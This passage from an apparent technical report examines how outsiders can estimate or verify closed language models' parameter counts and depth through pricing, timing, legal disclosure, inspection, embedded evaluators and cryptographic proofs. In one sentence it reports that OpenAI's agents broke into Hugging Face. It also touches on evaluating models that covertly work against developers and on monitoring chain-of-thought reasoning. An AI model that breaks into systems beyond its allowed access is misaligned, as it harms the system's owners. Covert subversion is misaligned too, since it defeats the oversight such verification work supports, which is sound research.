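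The timing relation also fails for newer designs. The Qwen 3.5 models needed a different β because only some of their layers compare every pair of tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute, measured the time to first token on four closed models from 2026. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, the time clearly curved upwards as prompts got longer, as the ℓ² term predicts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 behaved very differently. The cause could be the models' attention design or the way the companies run them, but an analyst couldn't use one formula for both families.

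### What limits speed

For each token after the first, the chips have to read the parameters they use from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The speed at which one user receives tokens therefore limits how many parameters the chips can be reading for each token.

Serving many users together, or batching, makes each token much cheaper because the chips read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. In a mixture of experts, different users' tokens go to different experts, so the speed of a busy service depends on nearly all the parameters, not just the active ones. In the earlier example of 64 experts with four chosen per token, one user's token uses 6% of the experts, but the tokens of 64 users together use about 98% if the router spreads them evenly.

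Consider a service that writes 100 tokens per second for each user and charges $10 per million output tokens. Suppose the model runs on eight NVIDIA H200 chips, each of which can read about 4.8 terabytes per second, and that the software achieves half of that. The chips can then read 192 gigabytes in the hundredth of a second available for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, that is 192 billion parameters.

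But the company might store parameters at 4 bits, or spread the model over 16 chips. The table shows what each choice implies, assuming a chip costs $3 per hour and each batch has 32 users.

| Bits per parameter | Chips | Parameters read per token step | Cost per million tokens | Margin at $10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 | 192 billion | $2.08 | 79% |
| 4 | 8 | 384 billion | $2.08 | 79% |
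| 8 | 16 | 384 billion | $4.17 | 58% |
| 4 | 16 | 768 billion | $4.17 | 58% |

Two ordinary engineering choices change the size estimate fourfold. The price isn't enough to determine the size, because the company's margin could be either 58% or 79%. These margins also depend on the batch size, which outsiders don't know.

All four sizes are upper limits under their own assumptions, because the chips also spend time reading stored information about each user's earlier text and exchanging data with each other. This leaves less time for reading parameters. But some services have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check at once, which makes the large model look faster, and therefore smaller, than it is.

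A company can also choose how fast to run a given model. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that the fastest possible service costs about three times as much per token as the minimum set by arithmetic alone. Two companies may therefore offer the same model at different speeds, with the faster service priced higher.

### Estimates from speed and price

The best-known estimates of this kind are Erdil's from December 2024, which put OpenAI's GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, ran at about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30 per million. Erdil used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to estimate how fast and how cheaply H200 chips could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it. GPT-4o's speed and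 price best fitted a version one-eighth the size of GPT-4.

He warned that the estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. It also depends on his unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, and any error in that figure would make the estimate wrong by the same proportion.

Erdil's size estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends heavily on the profit margin he assumed. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. Erdil wrote that a very well optimised system might run the full-size GPT-4 at that speed and price without making a loss. He settled on 400 billion parameters partly because he thought Anthropic charged well above cost. If Anthropic charged only its cost, the same speed and price could fit a model more than four times as large.

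More recent estimates have the same weakness. A LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, calculates that Anthropic's gross margin would have risen from 83–84% to 87–89% if it had reduced Claude Opus from 650 billion active parameters to 400 billion while keeping the total at 3 trillion. An outsider would need to know Anthropic's margin to within a few percentage points to tell these sizes apart by price.

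Size can also be estimated from price statistically, without modelling the hardware. *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, 2026) compared the input prices and parameter counts of models whose size is known, and found a correlation of 0.38 for models from 2024, 0.55 for 2025 and 0.80 for 2026. Even so, its estimates for closed models are hard to believe. Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $5 per million input tokens, is estimated to have 46 trillion parameters, with a range of 14 to 150 trillion. That is nearly nine times the 5.3 trillion in the first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

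The cause is probably the margin again. Price rises more slowly than size in their data, so their estimates of size rise faster than price. The 2026 estimates quadruple each time the price doubles. If Anthropic's markup were four times that of a typical company in the data, correcting for the difference would divide the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 16, to about 2.9 trillion parameters.

Fitting each year separately causes another odd result. The estimate is 74 trillion parameters for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but 11 trillion for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, although GPT-5.4 costs more. Premoli and colleagues reject their own estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro, about 145,000 trillion parameters, because no other model in the data is nearly as expensive.

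Price is an unreliable guide to a model's size, even when the size is public and several companies compete to serve the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosted open-weight models with similar active parameter counts can have different prices. Many hosts seem to set their prices close to the developer's own, regardless of their costs. Speed varied much more between hosts than price did, so a timing from one host may reflect its equipment more than the model.

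Price and speed are more useful for comparing two models from the same company at the same time, since the models may share hardware and have similar margins. If one costs a fifth as much as the other and runs three times as fast, it probably uses fewer parameters per token. Even then, the company may have priced that model low to win customers.

### What outsiders can still observe

All the leading services publish their prices, and none can hide how long a response takes. Epoch AI's measurements show that timing still provides information about recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. A provider could obscure it by adding random delays, but averaging over many requests would remove most of the effect, and customers dislike waiting. Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle because it adds an unknown amount of time before the first visible token. Ellis and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever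 their test models allowed it, but a closed service may not offer that choice.

Sources disagree about how many log-probabilities commercial services expose. Ellis and colleagues write that most now give only one per token and accept no logit bias. *What do your logits know?* (2026) suggests that real services still expose enough scores to leak information, and tests a case where the user sees the top 20. Access may well differ between companies and between models of the same company, so a tester has to check each model's documentation.

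A list of the top 20 tokens would not be enough to make the 2024 method work again. Repeating a prompt returns the same 20 tokens, and a different prompt usually has a different top 20, so the table still has gaps. Without a bias, the tester would again have to rely on random sampling to fill them. If the service gives no log-probabilities, the tester can estimate each token's probability by counting how often it appears, but measuring the probability of a 1-in-100,000 token to within 10% would take about 10 million requests for a single prompt.

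## Checking a developer's figures through disclosure and inspection

Outsiders would not need to estimate these figures if developers disclosed them and outsiders could confirm them. A company can, for example, announce its model's parameter count, file it with an authority, or let an inspector check it. Readers can compare an announcement only with outside estimates, which are often off by a factor of three. The company can be fined for a false filing, but an authority that reads only the filing still depends on the company's word. An inspector can count the parameters directly from the stored weights, as long as the company has produced the right files.

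Public statements are becoming less informative. In the Stanford index that gave six companies no points for information about their models, the average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, although Stanford also changed the questions.

Companies sometimes publish a related quantity instead. thezvi mentions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of 7.4. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, but so do models with better training data, and an outsider can't separate the two effects.

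### What EU law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. Annex XI of the Act lists what providers must record for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A shorter list covers what they must tell companies that build the model into their own products. Both lists include the number of parameters, which the European Commission's *Annex 12* puts in the same item as the architecture. Providers don't have to publish either document. Those that release a model's weights and architecture under a free licence are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

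The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply, and its transparency chapter includes a form for the documentation. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so both have to show in some other way that their documentation is good enough.

According to the copy in IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, providers record the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures and tick one of eight ranges, from "1—500M" to ">1T". The AI Office receives the figure itself, but only on request. National authorities and downstream providers get the range.

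Two significant figures are precise enough for almost any purpose, since rounding changes the count by less than 5%. The ranges are much less useful for frontier models because the top range has no upper limit. It would include Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Detkov and colleagues tested. It would also include GPT-5.5, whether the right estimate is 1.5 trillion or 9.7 trillion parameters. A downstream provider who saw the form could use it to test a lower bound, such as Nikolić's 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6, but not to settle the disagreement over GPT-5.5.

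The form has much less room for the architecture. In the items Dastra reproduces, the recommended length is 20 words for a general description, "e.g. a transformer architecture", and 100 words for the design specifications and the reasons behind them. The form has no separate item for active parameters, layers or hidden dimension. It does have one for the maximum input size, which matters least of the three numbers in Sheffield and colleagues' shortcut for depth. All three would fit into 20 words ("transformer, 32 layers, hidden dimension 4,096, context 8,192 tokens"), but a provider could complete the form without giving the number of layers or the hidden dimension.

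An authority could recover a rough active count from other parts of the file. Annex XI also requires the amount of training computation and the number of data points. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so

active parameters ≈ training operations / (6 × training tokens)

If a company reports 10²⁵ operations and 32 trillion tokens, the model should have about 52 billion active parameters. This check fails if the company counts data points in a unit other than tokens, or if much of the computation went into reinforcement learning. It also can't detect false figures that the company has made consistent with each other.

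Parameter counts have little legal effect under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a recital under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. Annex XIII lists the number of parameters first among the criteria for deciding that a model poses systemic risk. But the Act already presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the Commission doesn't need to consider such a model's parameter count.

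The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand the documentation and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing or supplying incorrect information. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it request access through the provider's service or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code would be enough to bound depth. The article doesn't explicitly mention weights, so a provider might dispute whether it has to hand them over.

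Officials must keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. If the AI Office asked for GPT-5.5's size, it could get an answer to two significant figures, but the public would still be debating estimates based on recall tests.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish a report listing the model's release date, languages, kinds of output and intended uses. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't require a parameter count or a description of the architecture. New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach, requiring safety frameworks and incident reports.

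California's law lets a developer remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes. The developer must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, so readers at least know that something is missing. It must also keep the complete version for five years.

### What an inspector would do

Developers store a model's weights as a collection of named arrays. Many open-weight releases use a format called safetensors, in which each file starts with a header that lists every array's name, number format and shape. To count the parameters, an inspector multiplies out each shape and adds up the results. Llama 3 8B has 291 arrays, nine in each of its 32 layers and three outside them. One layer looks like this:

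| Arrays | Shape of each | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query, output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 |
| Key, value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 8,388,608 |
| Three feed-forward tables | 14,336 × 4,096, one of them transposed | 176,160,768 |
| Two sets of normalisation factors | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Total | | 218,112,000 |

The 32 layers have 6,979,584,000 parameters. The two embedding tables and the final normalisation add 1,050,677,248, which brings the total to 8,030,261,248, the same as the formula gave.

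File size provides a second check. At two bytes each, 8.03 billion parameters should take up about 16.1 gigabytes, plus a header of tens of kilobytes. Some computers would report the same file as 15.0 gigabytes because they count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, which is 7% more than a billion. A file of 32 gigabytes would mean either four bytes per parameter or twice as many parameters, and the header shows which. Checkpoints saved partway through can be much larger, since they often include records that the algorithm needs to resume training. At a typical 12 extra bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of this model would take up about 112 gigabytes.

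Some compressed file formats pack eight 4-bit parameters into one 32-bit number, so the header lists a query table with 16.8 million parameters as an array of 512 by 4,096, or 2.1 million entries. An inspector who added up the array sizes without reading the code that unpacks the parameters would count only an eighth of that table's parameters.

The inspector also needs the code to see how the model uses the arrays. It may use one array twice, ignore another, or run 16 stored layers twice each. To look for padding, the inspector can run a large sample of text through a mixture-of-experts model and record which experts the router picks. If it never picks 50 of the 128 experts, the company would need to explain why. More careful padding, such as copied units with halved outgoing weights, would pass this test, so the inspector would also have to search for near-duplicate units.

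| Quantity | What the inspector needs | What the inspector does | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | Headers of the weight files, code | Adds up the array shapes | Whether all the parameters are useful |
| Active parameters | Headers, code | Adds up the arrays that one token uses | Whether to include embedding tables |
| Depth | Code, settings, maximum context length | Runs a depth calculator | Which intermediate states people can read |
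| Functional structure | Weights, code, enough chips to run the model | Repeats a specified experiment | How to interpret the result |

Checking the first three rows doesn't require reading any weight values. The headers of a model like Llama 3 8B would fit in an email, and nobody could run the model with them alone, but a competitor would learn the whole layout from them. If the company objects to revealing the layout, the inspector could use the company's machines to run an agreed program that prints only the total and the depth bound.

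Functional measures are more demanding because the inspector has to run the model, read its internal activity and change parts of it. At 8 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up 1.05 terabytes, which just fits in the 1.13 terabytes of memory on eight H200 chips. Renting those chips for a week costs about $4,000 at the earlier price of $3 per chip per hour. That is affordable, but measures like the learning coefficient remain unproven on models that large.

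All of this describes the files that the company produced, and linking them to the model that customers use requires a separate check.

### Is access through the service enough?

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. They distinguish this from white-box access to the weights and internal activity. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to things like documentation, code, training data and the company's own test results.

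One argument for giving auditors a model's weights is that it makes testing more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one token in a 20-token prompt can make a model misbehave. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 2.6 million possible changes, and a black-box auditor has to try them one by one. An auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient, which estimates the effect of every change at once, and then try only the most promising ones. White-box auditors can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability that seems absent is only suppressed.

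They also argue that tests on outputs can miss problems. Black-box auditors can't study the parts of a system separately, so auditors may mistake a model whose bad answers are filtered out for a well-behaved one. A finite set of prompts may miss rare failures, and explanations that auditors derive from outputs alone are often unreliable.

These arguments concern safety audits, where a black-box test can at least discover a failure. The case for access beyond queries is much stronger for size and depth, because an auditor can't verify either with queries alone, no matter how many they make.

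Two years later, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often still get limited access, information and time. They note that the EU's code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and they propose a common way to describe the types and levels of access. Without one, when a company claims it gave an evaluator deep access, readers can't tell whether the evaluator saw the weights or just had a higher limit on requests.

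### Why developers limit access

Security is the most serious objection to giving out weights. Anyone who copies them has the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 fits on a portable drive. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the developer's premises or through a controlled remote connection, under contracts like those that financial auditors sign.

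Evaluators have also developed their own precautions. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assigns information to one of six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, which limits how much any one employee could leak (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). This system protects documents and conversations, but it would not justify copying a frontier model's weights to an evaluator's own servers. None of the measures in the table above would require that.

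Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the evaluator can leak one just by publishing a result. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A parameter count is also commercially sensitive, because competitors can use it to work out how much the model costs to run and therefore how far Anthropic could cut its prices.

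Evaluators may need the information that developers keep secret. A person familiar with such dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions (reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). For example, a looped design with unreadable memory might give a company an advantage over its competitors, but it would also determine how much of the model's reasoning people can't monitor.

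Cost is a weaker reason, at least for size and depth, because an inspector who has the files needs only hours to check them. Long visits are more expensive, mainly because they take up the time of the company's own engineers. For one of the pilots described below, OpenAI is paying for computing, devices and desks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access" too. Both companies have since started doing this.

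On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public. METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest, at which evaluators need approval to publish.

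Press reports disagree about whether METR can see the architecture. The Reuters report that CNA carried lists model architecture among the things that "will remain off limits", along with customer data and legally privileged information. A shorter version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions "certain model architecture details" only as something Anthropic may redact from published work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says both that staff may not share information about architecture and that Anthropic may redact it. This version is probably right, since it reconciles the other two. If so, six people with desks at Anthropic could have most of the access of a risk team and still be unable to calculate the model's depth. If METR can in fact see the architecture, Anthropic could still redact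 the depth from anything METR publishes.

METR's first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

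A reader of that report has to trust METR's judgement, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redaction would be less of a problem for a parameter count or a depth bound. These figures need no interpretation once the parties have agreed on the counting rules, so an evaluator could confirm a claim such as "below 5 trillion parameters" without revealing anything else.

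OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. The list includes "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", monitoring systems and technical documentation. An inspector with the checkpoints and source code could fill in every row of the table above. The agreements with the four organisations are much narrower than the list.

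| Evaluator | Subject | Access to models | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and training checkpoints, for a team of six over four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from that run's checkpoints | Not specified in the announcement's summary |
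| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, for six weeks | Released models only |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The four subjects do not include a model's size or depth. Sampling from a checkpoint means running it and reading its output, which is still black-box access, although to a model the public can't reach. Goodfire comes closest to measuring functional structure because its researchers study models' internal activity. But OpenAI's own staff are the main audience, so outsiders may see little of the result.

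Apollo Research's work has the clearest connection with depth. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas, including whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable, which depends partly on the model's opaque serial depth. With the code for both models, Apollo could check OpenAI's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's in an afternoon and publish a yes or no without revealing either architecture. Apollo would have to request the code, because the materials OpenAI lists for the first stage include checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, but not source code.

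An outside assessor may not get all the access it requests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff can request more access and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, may ask for redactions of intellectual property, and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about internal-only models. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

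Conversations with engineers could fill some gaps, such as a model's parameter count. Apollo may publish what it learns this way only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that assessors can speak freely only with pre-approved employees and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

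The critics are right that this isn't the access Altman promised. But for checking a model's complexity, a short visit to inspect the weight files and the code that runs them would be more useful than a year of messages and meetings.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is unlikely to lead to such a visit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text specifies no common auditor or single testing method, and the companies will meet to develop standards.

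An auditor could do that job well without learning how many parameters the model has. The model's depth matters more, because if a company relies on reading its models' chain of thought as a control, the strength of that control depends on the architecture. A serious auditor would therefore have a reason to ask for the code, but the accord doesn't oblige the company to provide it. Companies also choose their own auditors, as CNA notes of the embedded programmes, so an auditor who insists on seeing the architecture may lose the contract to one who doesn't.

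## Proving which model is running without revealing its weights

An inspector who has counted the parameters in a company's weight files still doesn't know whether customers are using that model. The company may have updated the model since the visit, may serve a compressed copy at busy times, or may send some questions to a cheaper model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on verifying AI, points out that a third party's test results may not be valid for a modified version. A developer may also want to prove a figure, such as the parameter count, to outsiders without letting anyone copy the weights.

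### Committing to a set of weights

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. A company that publishes the fingerprint of its weights has committed to those weights, because any others would not match it.

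Many systems arrange the hashing as a Merkle tree, so that the company can later show part of the file without the rest. For Llama 3 8B at 16 bits per parameter, it could work like this:

1. Split the 16.1 GB of weights into about 16,000 blocks of 1 MB and hash each block.
2. Hash the fingerprints in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on. After 14 rounds only one fingerprint is left, called the root, and the company publishes it.
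3. To show that a block belongs to the model, supply the block and the 14 neighbouring fingerprints needed to recompute the root. These take up 448 bytes.

A plain fingerprint still lets anyone who suspects that a "new" model is really an open-weight one check by hashing the open weights and comparing the results. A company can prevent this by mixing random numbers into the blocks before hashing.

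The root is 256 bits long whether the model has 8 billion parameters or 8 trillion, so no one can infer the model's size from it alone. But if an inspector computes the root on site from the same files whose parameters they counted, outsiders can then check whether a later claim concerns those files.

### From a commitment to a proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Here the statement is that some set of weights matches the published commitment and, in the stated architecture, turns this prompt into this output. The steps are roughly as follows:

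1. The company publishes the architecture and the commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and records every intermediate number.
3. It writes the forward pass as a long list of equations that connect the weights, the intermediate numbers and the output.
4. It commits to the intermediate numbers as well.
5. It hashes everything so far to get unpredictable "challenge" numbers, and uses these to combine the equations into a few short checks. The company didn't know the challenges when it made its commitments, so it couldn't choose false numbers that would pass.
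6. The user recomputes the challenges and verifies the short checks.

A random challenge can save work when checking a multiplication. Suppose a company claims that multiplying the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. A checker can catch the error without redoing the multiplication by picking a random list, such as (2, 3). Multiplying the second table by this list gives (28, 38), and multiplying the first table by that result gives (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed product by (2, 3) gives (104, 239) instead, so the claim is false.

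Checking the product of two 4,096 by 4,096 tables this way takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute it. If the checker works modulo a prime near 2 billion and picks the random numbers from that whole range, a false product has at most about a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing. Proof systems for language models often use a related method called sumcheck, in which the checker sees only a few numbers calculated from the tables.

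Those few numbers still depend on the weights, so a zero-knowledge system adds random masks to keep them from revealing anything about the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that leaves the numbers unmasked. It is meant for open-weight models, whose weights are already public. Solberg warns that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

### The largest proofs so far

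Proofs for language models used to be too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days (803 seconds per token) to prove a 2,000-token reply from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. A prover can instead run the finished reply through the network in one pass, the way a service processes a prompt, and prove all the tokens together.

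The largest model with a complete published proof appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion total parameters and about 17 billion active. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, the system that produced the proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the size of FlashProve's proofs and the time to check them, and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) gives its proving times. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a well-known system from 2024.

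| System | Model | What it proved | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | One inference | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | – | – |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221–226 s | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s |

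The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even when it handles one request at a time, FlashProve is about 900 times faster than VerInf.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) scaled to the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, in a single run, by proving only a sample of the layers. Checking eight of that model's 80 layers at random would have only a 10% chance of catching a single falsified layer, but checking almost any layer would reveal if the company had run a different model altogether.

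Nobody appears to have published a proof for a model with a trillion parameters, but size alone doesn't seem to rule one out. Razzaq notes that FlashProve's work grows with the number of active parameters. Mistral Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, about three times as many as Maverick, so proving a batch of 24 requests might take 11 or 12 minutes. FlashProve's one-time commitment step takes 39 minutes for Maverick. If that time grows with total parameters, the step would take about an hour and 40 minutes for Large 4. These estimates are extrapolations that assume the same short requests.

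Length is the more serious limit. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, and a reasoning model may write many times that before it answers. Sable has proved 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, but the model had only 32 billion parameters.

Proving which model produced a reply takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model on the same text with ordinary software. A company wouldn't do that for every reply, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a few replies chosen at random after customers have received them. If the company had used another model for 10% of its replies, a random sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add less than 10% to the company's GPU time.

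### The proved model and the served model

An honest company might be unable to produce a proof, so an auditor can't treat every missing proof as evidence of cheating. Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Different chips and batch sizes change the order. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove an integer version of the model, which always gives the same result.

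Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At a rate of 7%, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in 1,000 tries. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model at every position, which is unsurprising given these rates.

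The company could serve the integer version to everyone, which may reduce quality only slightly. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a knowledge test and a maths test. FlashProve can also accept tokens other than the integer model's top-ranked token, but that weakens the proof. If two tokens are acceptable at each of 50 places in a reply, about 10¹⁵ different replies would pass, and another model could have selected which one to send.

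In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes proving the floating-point computation itself. The company commits to the intermediate numbers of the real run, then proves random pieces of it, allowing for rounding in each. At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would take more than six times as many samples. The design is at an early stage, and its main full test used a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

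Software errors are a separate risk. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol, but they didn't verify the fast program that people would normally use to check a reply. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

### Hardware that attests what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how such an environment identifies the software inside it. When a program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program they expected.

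To identify a model this way, the attested program has to hash the weight files as it loads them and include the hash in its report. It could also calculate the parameter count from the array shapes and report that. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar procedure for safety tests. The auditor loads encrypted test code and data into a fresh environment, and the developer loads the encrypted model. The environment publishes the test result with a signed report. Users can later prompt the model in such an environment and get a report linking it to the audited model.

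Running a model in a chip's secure mode slows it far less than producing a cryptographic proof. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 chips lost only 4–8% of their speed in this mode. *Attestable Audits* listed the lack of support for using several GPUs together as a limitation, which would exclude most frontier models. NVIDIA's Blackwell systems can now encrypt the links between GPUs.

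Attestation requires trust in the manufacturer. Song lists its signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. Researchers have broken several generations of secure hardware through such leaks or by attaching equipment to the memory. Physical attacks are a particular concern here because the developer whose claim is being checked may own the machines. Someone also has to read the attested program, since a signed fingerprint of a program nobody has read proves very little. Song adds that attestation for confidential GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

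Anthropic has described Confidential Inference, a set of tools that would use attested servers to protect its model weights from theft and its customers' data from exposure. No leading developer appears to have run a public trial in which outsiders used secure hardware to confirm which model answered them. FlashProve hasn't been deployed in commercial Claude services, and Ticong reports that Anthropic calls it an unmaintained research artifact.

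### Statistical tests of served models

If the claimed model has open weights, a customer can test a service without the company's help. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. The customer can do this by repeatedly shuffling the replies between the sets and counting how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones.

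*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applied such a test to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's reference weights. If all 31 had matched the reference, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced only one or two such results. The test doesn't show why a service differed. The service may have compressed the weights, used different settings or introduced a bug.

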